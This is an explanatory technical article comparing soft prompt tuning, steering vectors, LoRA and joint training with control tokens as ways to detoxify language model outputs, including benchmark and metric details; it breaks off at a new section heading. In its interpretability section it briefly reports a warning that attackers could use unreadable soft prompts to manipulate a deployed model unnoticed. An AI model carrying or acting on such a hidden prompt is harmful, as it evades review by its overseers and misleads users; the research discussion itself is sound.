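# Soft Prompt Tuning and Joint Weight Training for Controlling Language Model Outputs

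## What soft prompts, steering vectors and weight training each change

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers have two broad ways to change how a model behaves, for example to stop it from answering an insult with another insult. They can leave the model unchanged and give it a few extra vectors (lists of numbers) that push its predictions in the wanted direction, or they can train it further, which changes the numbers inside it. Some developers do this training while an extra vector is present. The approaches differ greatly in how many numbers they adjust, and also in where those numbers are.

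### From text to loss

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) writes a prompt of *T* tokens as a matrix with *T* rows and *d* columns. Every later step uses this matrix rather than the words, so a row that matches no token's embedding is still a valid input.

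The matrix then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer replaces every row with a new vector, called an activation. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a query, and for that position and all earlier ones it computes a key and a value. It then averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the query. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary that it comes next.

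The weights, together written θ, are the stored numbers that these computations use. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a known text. For a single token, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. Each training step moves every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times. The gradient can also be computed for input vectors, so a trainer can freeze every weight and still train an input.

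### Three training problems

Let *D* be a set of examples, each pairing an input *x* with a wanted output *y*, and let *g* be a guidance vector, meaning any vector that a model receives to mark or push a behaviour. The total loss is

$$L(\theta, g) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid g, x, y_{<t})$$

Write θ₀ for the weights as the original training left them. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze the weights at θ₀ and trained only a soft prompt *P*, a short sequence of vectors that sits among the input embeddings and matches no real words. This is prompt tuning:

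$$\min_{P}\ L(\theta_0, P)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning has no guidance vector and moves the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L(\theta, \varnothing)$$

Joint training moves the weights while a guidance vector is present. The trainer either learns the vector at the same time or fixes it beforehand at some value *g*₀:

$$\min_{\theta,\, g}\ L(\theta, g) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\theta}\ L(\theta, g_0)$$

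After joint training, the vector can be kept or removed. Methods that use control tokens keep it. These special tokens have learned embeddings and label training text by an attribute such as toxicity. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried an early version in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" marker in front of documents, trained the small model GPT-2 further on the result, and then put the "nontoxic" marker in front of every test prompt.

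Other methods remove the vector after training. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights learn less of the trait. Inoculation prompting does the same with text. The trainer includes an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and leaves it out when the model is deployed. The instruction's embeddings correspond to *g*₀.

Prompt tuning is the special case of joint training in which the weights stay at θ₀, so the lowest training loss that joint training can reach is never higher than the lowest that prompt tuning can reach. This guarantee applies only to the examples in *D*, not to out-of-distribution text (test data that differ in kind from the training data) or to abilities that *D* never exercised.

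### Where each method acts

Prompt tuning changes only the model's input. The frozen layers process the trained vectors together with the user's text, as they would process ordinary words. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) also freezes the weights, but trains extra key and value vectors at every layer for the attention steps to use. Training these vectors directly was unstable, so Li and Liang used a large auxiliary network to generate them from a smaller trained matrix, then discarded both the network and the matrix after training.

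A steering vector is a direction added to the model's internal activations. *ConVAWG* (2026), a framework for generating synthetic abusive dialogue, uses the common formula *h′* = *h* + α*v*, where *h* is an activation at a chosen layer, *v* is a direction of length one, and α is the strength. Its *v* is the average difference between activations on toxic comments and on clean ones, so computing it requires no gradient training. *ConVAWG* adds the vector to make text more toxic, and a negative α would shift text toward being less toxic.

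Researchers can also learn *v* from data. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares difference-in-means vectors with vectors learned with the next-token loss or from contrasting sets of responses. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) rates trained vectors as more effective, but α normally has to be chosen carefully for each vector to keep the text quality from suffering. The paper's solution is to train α and *v* together, which it calls "joint training". The model's weights stay frozen, so the method belongs with prompt tuning rather than weight training.

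Full-parameter fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weights in a restricted way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original weight matrix *W*₀ frozen and add the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\quad r \ll \min(d,k)$$

Training updates only *A* and *B*. *B* starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. Afterwards the developer can add *BA* to *W*₀ and run the result as an ordinary model with no extra computation per token, whereas a soft prompt always takes up some of the space available for input. In the three problems above, LoRA minimises over θ but lets θ differ from θ₀ only by updates of the form *BA*. Many experiments described as weight training use LoRA, and their results need not hold for full-parameter fine-tuning.

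| Method | Numbers that training changes | Where they act |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | A few input vectors | Input embeddings |
| Prefix-tuning | Key and value vectors | Attention, at every layer |
| Steering vector | One direction, or nothing if computed | Activations, usually at a chosen layer |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices per adapted weight matrix | Inside the adapted matrices |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Throughout the model |
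| Joint training | Weights (all, or LoRA only), plus the vector if learned | Throughout the model and wherever the vector enters |

A method's name does not always show whether it changes the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Soft prompts*, a guide to a widely used software library, lists P-tuning as a soft-prompt method that inserts trained vectors anywhere in the input. But Lester and colleagues point out that P-tuning achieved its strong results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, only with joint training, which updates the prompt and the main model weights together.

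### Counting the trained numbers

Google's T5 XXL has 11 billion weights, and each of its embeddings holds 4,096 numbers. A soft prompt of five vectors therefore has

$$5 \times 4{,}096 = 20{,}480$$

trained numbers, or one for every 537,000 weights in the model. Most of the experiments by Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors, which makes 409,600 numbers. At the other extreme, Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, mention prompts of only 512 numbers.

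The count for prefix-tuning must also include the layers. The medium version of GPT-2 has 24 layers, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so each prefix position adds 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Five positions add about 250,000, which is the figure Li and Liang give for one of their tasks. For LoRA, the count per matrix is the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical dimension and 8 as a typical rank. A square matrix of that size has 16.8 million weights, and its LoRA correction has 65,536. That is about three times as many numbers as in the five-vector prompt, and a model has many such matrices.

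Training fewer parameters does not shorten training proportionally, because each step still has to run the whole model and backpropagate through it. Li and Liang report that one pass over 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix-tuning and about 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning, so training a thousandth as many parameters cut the time by about a third.

The methods also differ in how much storage they need. Suppose a developer wants ten behaviours from T5 XXL, which takes up 42 GiB per copy according to Lester and colleagues. The figures below assume four bytes per number, which roughly matches that size.

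| Approach | Storage for ten behaviours |
|---|---|
| Full-parameter fine-tuning, one run per behaviour | 420 GiB |
| Prompt tuning, five vectors per behaviour | 42 GiB plus 0.8 MiB |
| Joint training of all weights, vector removed, one run per behaviour | 420 GiB |
| Joint training of all weights, ten control tokens in one run | 42 GiB plus 0.16 MiB |

Joint training does not always take much more storage, because ten control tokens can share one retrained model. Adding an eleventh behaviour would mean training the weights again, though, whereas adding an eleventh soft prompt changes nothing else. LoRA removes most of the remaining difference in storage. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, Hu and colleagues put a full copy at 350 GB and a small LoRA correction at 35 MB. Ten behaviours would then need 350.35 GB with LoRA, compared with 3.5 TB for ten full copies. Training LoRA corrections jointly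 with a guidance vector saves nearly as much, so storage is a reason to avoid full copies but hardly a reason to avoid weight training itself.

### Why toxic replies are a hard test

A toxic reply is one that a classifier or a human rater judges rude, hateful or abusive. People online very often answer one toxic statement with another, and *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) observes that dialogue models trained on such conversations tend to do the same. If abuse often follows abuse in the training text, a model lowers its training loss by giving an abusive reply a high probability after an insult. A method that prevents toxic replies has to overcome this tendency when the user's own message makes such a reply more likely.

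A less obvious form of the same problem is that models agree with offensive comments. For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers label 2,000 Reddit threads, along with replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3. Human replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time and with safe comments 13% of the time. The researchers suspect that people who disagree with an offensive comment mostly stay silent. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

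DialoGPT's developers had already removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which mostly reduced profanity. Only 3% of the model's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies, but it still produced 179 offensive replies in 2,000. The labels are noisy. The five workers on each thread agreed only weakly about stance, and less about model replies than about human ones.

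Reddit may also not represent conversation in general. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that the first reply to the first toxic tweet was itself toxic in only a small number of Twitter conversations. When that reply was toxic, the rest of the conversation had a mean toxicity score of 0.91, compared with 0.03 when it was not. These few conversations can still supply a model with long runs of abuse.

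### How researchers score toxicity

The standard test set is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from English web pages linked on Reddit. They scored sentences for toxicity from 0 to 1, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The set has about 100,000 prompts, averaging 12 tokens. About 22,000 of them count as toxic themselves, with scores of 0.5 or more. The model being tested generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.

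Two measures summarise the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Take two prompts with four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores | Highest | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
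| B | 0.30, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.40 | No |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55, and toxicity probability is 0.5, because one of the two prompts has a toxic continuation. The average of all eight scores is only 0.25, and one continuation in eight is toxic. If a method lowers the 0.70 to 0.45 and changes nothing else, toxicity probability drops to zero, but expected maximum toxicity drops only to 0.425.

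Both measures are based on the worst case, so they depend heavily on the number of samples. If 3% of a model's continuations are toxic, independently of one another, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation is 53% with 25 samples and 9% with three. Saglam and Kalogerias take three samples per prompt, using a setting that leaves little randomness, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those from 25 samples.

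For GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues found an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.51 after non-toxic ones. The toxicity probabilities were 0.88 and 0.48, so almost half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. In the original human-written sentences, the toxicity of the two halves was nearly uncorrelated (−0.08), so the gap between 0.75 and 0.51 does not simply reproduce a pattern in those sentences. Because the test uses continuations of web sentences, a good score does not show that a model will answer an abusive person politely. Testing that requires dialogue data, such as the toxic Wikipedia comments to which Adolphs and colleagues had their models respond.

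A model that produced only blank text would score perfectly on toxicity, so studies also check quality. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model assigns three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Lower perplexity is better, but it does not guarantee fluent writing.

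"Perplexity" can refer to two different quantities, and *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports both. One is how well the steered model predicts 20,000 fixed Wikipedia sentences, which tests for damage to the model. The other is how improbable the steered model's output is under a separate model, which tests the output itself. The paper also includes a multiple-choice knowledge test.

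It also uses a judge, a second language model that is given a text with instructions and returns a verdict. Judge scores are usually shares or averages. If a judge marks 30 of 200 replies as toxic before training and 12 afterwards, the rate has fallen from 15% to 6%. A judge can consider the whole exchange, which matters for a reply like "exactly right" that is offensive only because of the comment before it. Rewording the judge's instructions may change the rate.

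### The end of the Perspective API

Gehman and colleagues took their scores from the Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, as did many later studies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, count 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of them for evaluating language models. The API scores a short text without the conversation around it.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the scores. Gehman and colleagues compared the classifier with their own judgments on two samples of 100 texts and found 88% agreement on human writing but only 80% on text from GPT-2, the more relevant kind here. They read a score of 0.5 as an even chance that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which exactly half the texts were toxic, a proportion that no real body of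 text matches. They seem right, and 0.5 is best treated as a conventional cut-off. Early versions of the classifier also gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", so a model could improve its score simply by avoiding mention of certain groups of people.

A worse problem for anyone comparing papers is that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM, a large public benchmark. The only safe way to compare methods with this classifier is to rerun them all and score their outputs afresh, as Saglam and Kalogerias did.

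That option will end after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw's *Perspective API* shuts down, according to the notice on its website. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline for those texts but can't be used to score a new model's outputs. They also found problems with the alternatives. Detoxify, the most used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and shares its idea of toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did.

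Published toxicity figures from different years are not directly comparable, even when they come from the same test set and classifier. A comparison between prompt tuning and joint training is meaningful only if one team scored both sets of outputs with the same version of the classifier.

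## The case for training only the prompt

People who favour training only the prompt point to how much a large model has already learned. Its training text included polite replies and abusive ones, careful proofs and careless ones, so a developer who wants one of these may only need to find an input that brings it out, without teaching the model anything new. Lester and Constant describe this as a "push", and suggest that larger models need less of one.

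Freezing the weights also prevents training on one task from overwriting what the model learned about another. Deleting the prompt restores the original model exactly. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which trains embeddings for invented words, presents this as a guarantee that users who leave the new word out of a request get the original model. LoRA offers nearly the same guarantee because a developer can subtract its correction from the weights, so reversibility is mainly an advantage over full-parameter fine-tuning.

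The experimental evidence for training only the prompt has become much stronger since 2021. Prompts still have limits that only weight changes can overcome, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues from theory.

### Catching up at 11 billion weights

Before prompt tuning, the usual way to control a frozen model was to write a prompt containing a few worked examples. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE this way. T5 XXL, which has a sixteenth as many weights, scored 89.3 after full fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues tried to close this gap with trained prompts, using T5 models of five sizes.

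On small models, prompt tuning scored lower than full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights, even in comparison with a T5 fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. Trained prompts overtook written ones at much smaller model sizes. T5 Large with a soft prompt outscored GPT-3 with a written prompt, although GPT-3 is more than 220 times its size.

Most model sizes needed about 20 prompt vectors for good results, but the largest, XXL, did well with one. Smaller models did best when the prompt started from the embeddings of the permitted answers, while the starting point made no difference at XXL. The researchers also trained five prompts per task and combined their predictions by vote, which raised the SuperGLUE score from an average of 90.5 for single prompts to 91.3.

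Before freezing the models for their main results, though, Lester and colleagues trained each T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original number. T5 had originally been trained to fill gaps in text, not to write ordinary answers. When they froze it without the extra training, the mid-sized models scored 0% on many tasks, often copying part of the question or returning nothing. XXL still did well, but prompt tuning on the smaller models depended on the extra training.

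### Turning an expert into 256 vectors

Most SuperGLUE answers are only a word or two long, but the best recent evidence comes from harder tasks, including competition mathematics and programming. Developers often train a separate expert for each subject with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. They then have to combine the experts into one model, and repeat the work whenever they add an expert. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead keep the model as it was before reinforcement learning and turn each expert into a soft prompt.

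The expert first answers questions from its subject, and a checking program discards the wrong answers. The remaining pairs of question *x* and answer *y* form the dataset *D*ⱼ for expert *j*. The researchers then train a prompt *P*ⱼ that makes those answers probable under the frozen earlier model θ₀:

$$\min_{P_j}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_j}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid P_j,x,y_{<t})\right]$$

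This is ordinary prompt tuning, except that the formula divides each answer's loss by its length |*y*|, so long solutions do not outweigh short ones. The prompt has 256 vectors and sits in the system message, the standing text that comes before a user's question. For GPT-OSS, a model with about 20 billion weights, each vector has 2,880 numbers, so training adjusts 256 × 2,880 = 737,280 numbers.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the expert's improvement that the prompt reproduces. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, one model solved 24.90% without a prompt and 45.65% with one, and its expert solved 44.05%. Recovery was therefore (45.65 − 24.90) / (44.05 − 24.90), or 108%. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and task, with models of 7 to 35 billion weights. Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of them, and the prompted model matched or beat its expert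 in 15.

That count is somewhat generous. The researchers used the test itself to choose the best checkpoint, and in one run recovery fell from a peak of 92.6% to 85.7% by the end of training. Some experts had hardly improved. One went from solving 11.4% of the software tasks to 12.8%, or seven more out of 500, so its prompt's recovery of 157% means little. In another of the 22 settings, the prompted model received the expert's predictions of where the bugs were, while the unprompted model had to find them itself. None of this could explain the 21-point gain above.

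The results show that a frozen model can produce expert-level solutions when it has the right 256 vectors. They are weaker evidence that prompt training could have found those vectors unaided, because every prompt was trained to copy an expert model whose weights had already been trained.

The results also give little reason to prefer a prompt to LoRA for a single behaviour. On GPT-OSS mathematics, a LoRA correction of similar size recovered 95.7% of the expert's gain, compared with 96.1% for a prompt trained on the same answers. In a separate series of runs, much shorter prompts also worked, recovering 51% of the gain with two vectors, 74% with eight and 90% with 32. Increasing the length from 256 to 512 vectors made the result worse.

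### Using several prompts together

The stronger argument for prompts is that developers can combine them without further training. A prompt trained on its own may fail when other prompts come before it, so in half of the training examples Zhang and colleagues put a random passage of 128 to 256 tokens, taken from other questions in the same subject, before the prompt. The loss excludes this passage, and the deployed model never receives it. To combine experts, the researchers place the experts' prompts one after another.

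They tested this with four experts that another team had trained from a 4-billion-weight model. The main competitor was multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which trains one model's weights to imitate all the experts on text the model itself generates. Another, TIES, merges the experts' weight changes directly.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
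| Original model | 55.94 | 58.61 | 44.38 | 42.71 | 50.41 |
| Each expert on its own subject | 81.77 | 66.92 | 50.44 | 67.33 | 66.61 |
| LoRA corrections merged with TIES | 81.41 | 64.00 | 56.66 | 62.67 | 66.19 |
| Experts merged with TIES | 81.25 | 65.42 | 57.07 | 66.12 | 67.47 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 83.28 | 66.24 | 55.21 | 66.42 | 67.79 |
| Each prompt on its own subject | 80.89 | 64.67 | 49.24 | 66.71 | 65.38 |
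| All four prompts together | 80.47 | 64.67 | 57.77 | 68.42 | 67.83 |

The four prompts averaged 67.83, effectively tying with weight-based distillation at 67.79. This is impressive because the prompts were trained separately, while distillation needed all four experts at once. The prompts also improved one another's results. For example, removing the mathematics prompt lowered the science score by 6.54 points.

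In the same experiment, training an expert to follow instructions caused clear forgetting in code, where its score fell from the original model's 58.61 to 52.69. With the prompt distilled from that expert, the code score was 62.57. Adding the other three prompts one at a time raised the four-subject average from 60.99 to 61.67, then 63.67, then 67.83.

Prompts can still interfere with each other. For example, adding the code prompt lowered the instruction score from 66.71 to 64.58. Training each new prompt with the earlier ones already in place gave a lower final average of 65.17, even though one might expect it to prevent this interference.

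On six benchmarks outside the four subjects, the combined prompts averaged 56.6, compared with 53.5 for multi-teacher distillation and 50.3 for the original model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, scores fell 3.6 points with distillation and 0.4 with the prompts. The lead over merged experts, which averaged 54.1, is less convincing because it comes mostly from tests of tool use and refusals. On the other four benchmarks, the prompts were ahead by only about half a point on average.

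### Serving many behaviours at once

A soft prompt passes through the model once at the start of a request. After that, the only extra work for each new token is attending to the prompt's stored keys and values. Unless the developer merges a LoRA correction into the weights, it adds calculations in every adapted layer for every token.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on one Nvidia B200 processor and gave each request its own prompt or its own rank-4 LoRA correction. With 32 requests running at once, the model generated 715 tokens per second with prompts, 299 with LoRA, and 721 with neither. For the slowest 5% of requests, the wait for the first token was at least 17 seconds with prompts and 39 seconds with LoRA.

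This setup is close to the worst case for LoRA, because a developer who wants the same behaviour for every user can merge the correction into the model's weights and avoid the slowdown. The requests were also very long, at 20,480 tokens, so 256 extra vectors lengthened them by only 1.25%. Each added expert takes up another 256 positions.

### What the mathematics prompt learned

Zhang and colleagues also examined how the GPT-OSS mathematics prompt changed the model's predictions. They gave the same written solutions to the expert and to the frozen model with and without the prompt, then compared the next-token probabilities at every position. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. With the prompt, the frozen model's average divergence from the expert fell from 0.225 to 0.030, a reduction of 87%.

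The tokens the prompt most often made more likely included "?", "But" and "Check", while "So" and "Thus" became less likely. The prompted model was more likely to check an intermediate result before building on it. A written instruction to check every intermediate result was a poor substitute for the prompt, closing only 2.1% of the gap.

The researchers then blocked different parts of the text from attending to the prompt. When only the response could attend to it, 80% of the improvement remained. When only the question could, 33% remained. The prompt therefore worked mainly by influencing the model as it wrote, and less by changing how it processed the question. This analysis covers only one prompt, but *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) also found that soft prompts and written prompts work through different internal mechanisms. Written prompts changed the model's intermediate layers in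 a way that soft prompts did not.

*The Geometry of Prompting* also found that soft prompts greatly weakened the model's internal representations for unrelated tasks. A frozen model keeps what it learned because its weights don't change, but it may perform as if it had forgotten those tasks while the prompt is attached.

### Steering tokens

Some developers want to combine simple requirements, such as "answer in German" and "use 70 to 90 words". Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, train a single input vector for each requirement. The same frozen model acts as both teacher and student. As teacher it receives the question *x* with a written instruction *I*, and as student it receives the question with the trained vector *e* instead. Training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's:

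$$\min_{e}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x, I)\ \|\ p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x, e)\big)$$

The researchers vary the instruction among ten paraphrases so that each behaviour vector does not depend on one phrasing. They then freeze these vectors and train one more, an "and" token that goes between two of them. It starts at zero, and an extra term in the loss keeps it from pointing in the same direction as any of the behaviour vectors.

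Radevski and colleagues trained the "and" token on pairs drawn from 11 behaviours and held back four others. The table shows the percentage of answers from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, that met every requirement. "New" combinations include at least one of the four held-back behaviours.

| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged LoRA corrections | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
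| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Instructions plus tokens | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The fairest comparison with LoRA uses the row for tokens placed side by side, because the "and" token was trained on pairs and the merged LoRA corrections were not. In that row, tokens tie with LoRA on familiar combinations and do much better on new ones. Written instructions also score lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, because some of the held-back behaviours are harder.

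Tokens did not beat written instructions everywhere. They were slightly behind on Llama3-8B and Gemma3-4B. On a test with four requirements, they scored 53.5% compared with 64.4% for instructions, and their success depended heavily on the order of the tokens. Using both together worked best in most tests and scored 67.5% with four requirements. The behaviours tested all concern language, length or format, which a program can check. It is not yet known whether tokens for tone or politeness combine as well.

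### Steering vectors on a few prompt tokens

Steering vectors usually act on every token, including the ones the model is generating. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, which trains a vector's strength α together with its direction *v*, applies the vector to only a few prompt tokens, often the first two and the last two, so it influences later tokens only through attention to those positions.

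Training α and *v* together is delicate because their product is what matters. If both change in one step, the product changes by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

If one of these terms is far larger than the others, training becomes unstable or one of the two quantities hardly changes. According to the paper, the two learning rates must vary inversely to keep all three terms at a steady size as the model's width *n* (the length of its activation vectors) grows. If the entries of *v* start at a size proportional to 1/√*n*, α should start at a size proportional to √*n*, and √*n* is 64 for a model of width 4,096.

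In the test, the model must work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into an otherwise fluent and relevant answer, with scores from 0 to 2. The best prompt-only vectors scored 0.80 on Gemma2-2B, compared with 0.70 for written prompts, and 1.10 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.06. On Gemma2-9B, written prompts scored higher, at 1.08 to 0.91.

The effect on other abilities was much larger. This table shows accuracy on a short set of arithmetic word problems while the model was steered towards an unrelated concept.

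| Steering method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Written prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Vector on every token | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Limiting the vector to a few prompt tokens avoided most of the damage, but the models still lost 19 to 29 points. Freezing the weights only preserves a model's performance without the vector, so anyone who steers a model this way needs to test it with the vector attached.

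### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

Soft prompts are harder to interpret than written instructions, which give a reviewer some idea of what the developer wanted. A soft prompt is a block of numbers, and the obvious way to read it is to find the vocabulary word nearest to each vector. Lester and colleagues found that these words often formed sensible groups, such as "technology" and "technological", but the prompts as a whole made little sense. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), replacing each vector with its nearest word produces gibberish and loses all of the performance gain.

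In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space away from natural language, so comparing them with words can be misleading. They warn that an attacker could use unreadable prompts to manipulate a deployed model unnoticed.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the word nearest to a trained vector can be misleading. In six models, 84–100% of the trained vectors were still closest to the randomly chosen word they had started from, so a reviewer looking up the nearest words would have found little more than the random starting list. The GPT-OSS vectors had hardly changed direction, even though training had raised the share of the gap they closed from 2% to 87%.

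A newer approach trains a model to translate soft prompts into text. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts for hundreds of tasks, then used LoRA to teach a copy of the same model to turn each prompt into a description of its task. They tested the descriptions by using them as written prompts and measuring how much the output overlapped with the correct answers. The soft prompts scored about 0.70. The descriptions scored 0.22, or roughly 32% of that, compared with 13% for an earlier method.

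That 32% makes the translator look worse than it is. On the training tasks, even the human-written descriptions scored only about 0.2, so a short instruction may be unable to express much of what a soft prompt contributes. A more serious problem is that a translation can be fluent and wrong. For a prompt trained to rate sentiment on a five-point scale, the translator described a task of sorting tweets into invitations, requests for retweets and information. Kongsomjit and colleagues also note that their translator describes the task, but not how the prompt makes the model solve it.

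Soft prompts are hard to interpret, which is a good reason to prefer written instructions where they work. It is a weaker reason to prefer weight training, since a LoRA correction is no easier to read. With either a soft prompt or a LoRA correction, a reviewer has to test what the model does.

### Fussy training and few users

Soft prompts can be hard to train well. Lester and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.3, 300 times the rate they used for full fine-tuning, and Lester and Constant say this large rate was important for good results. The tie between four prompts and multi-teacher distillation also depended on the training settings. With AdamW, a standard optimiser, the four prompts averaged 64.50 without the random passages and 66.60 with them. They matched distillation only after Zhang and colleagues switched to another optimiser, Muon. Zhang and colleagues chose the optimiser and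 learning rate on one of the four test sets.

The other methods have similar weaknesses. With steering tokens on Qwen3-4B, initializing the "and" token from the ordinary word "and" gave 55.2% on new pairs. Adding the term that keeps it distinct from the other tokens raised this to 70.8%. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports high sensitivity to learning rates and starting sizes, but a developer can tune these once for each layer of a model and reuse them for every later vector.

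Few people publish soft prompts. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, found that 48,007 of 49,982 adapter configurations on Hugging Face used LoRA and 640 used prompt tuning. These counts exclude companies' private adapters, and popularity is a poor guide to quality. Still, a soft prompt offers little advantage over a merged LoRA correction to someone who wants one behaviour from one model. The main benefits of soft prompts, switching between behaviours and serving many of them together, matter mostly to organisations that need many behaviours.

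## The case for training the weights together with control tokens

Training only a prompt works well when the frozen model already makes the distinction a developer cares about. Supporters of control tokens prefer to teach the model that distinction directly. They label the training text as wanted or unwanted, train the weights on the labeled text, and use a learned token to select the wanted kind of text when the model is in use.

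A classifier first scores every piece of training text, for example each sentence for toxicity. The developer chooses a threshold, then puts a "good" token in front of the sentences that pass and a "bad" token in front of the rest. Ordinary next-token training on this labelled text updates all the weights, including the embeddings of the two tokens. Once the model is in use, the developer's software inserts the "good" token before the model writes. If *xⁱ* is a sentence, *x*^{<i} is the text before it and *c*(*i*) is its label, training solves

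$$\min_{\theta,\,g_{\text{good}},\,g_{\text{bad}}}\ -\sum_{i}\log p_\theta\big(x^{i}\mid g_{c(i)},\,x^{<i}\big)$$

This is joint training with one learned vector per label.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple reason to expect it to work. An ordinary model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text it is continuing. Write *w* for the next token, *u* for the text so far and *z* for the kind. The model's prediction is then

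$$P(w\mid u)=\sum_{z} P(z\mid u)\,P(w\mid u,z)$$

The first factor, the model's guess about the kind of conversation, depends on whoever wrote the context. Suppose that after a user's insult the model assigns probability 0.8 to the conversation being abusive, and that an insult comes next with probability 0.5 in abusive conversations and 0.01 in polite ones. The model then produces an insult with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.402. A token that fixed *z* as "polite" would reduce this to 0.01. Real tokens reduce it by less, because an abusive context still affects the prediction.

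### From source labels to reward labels

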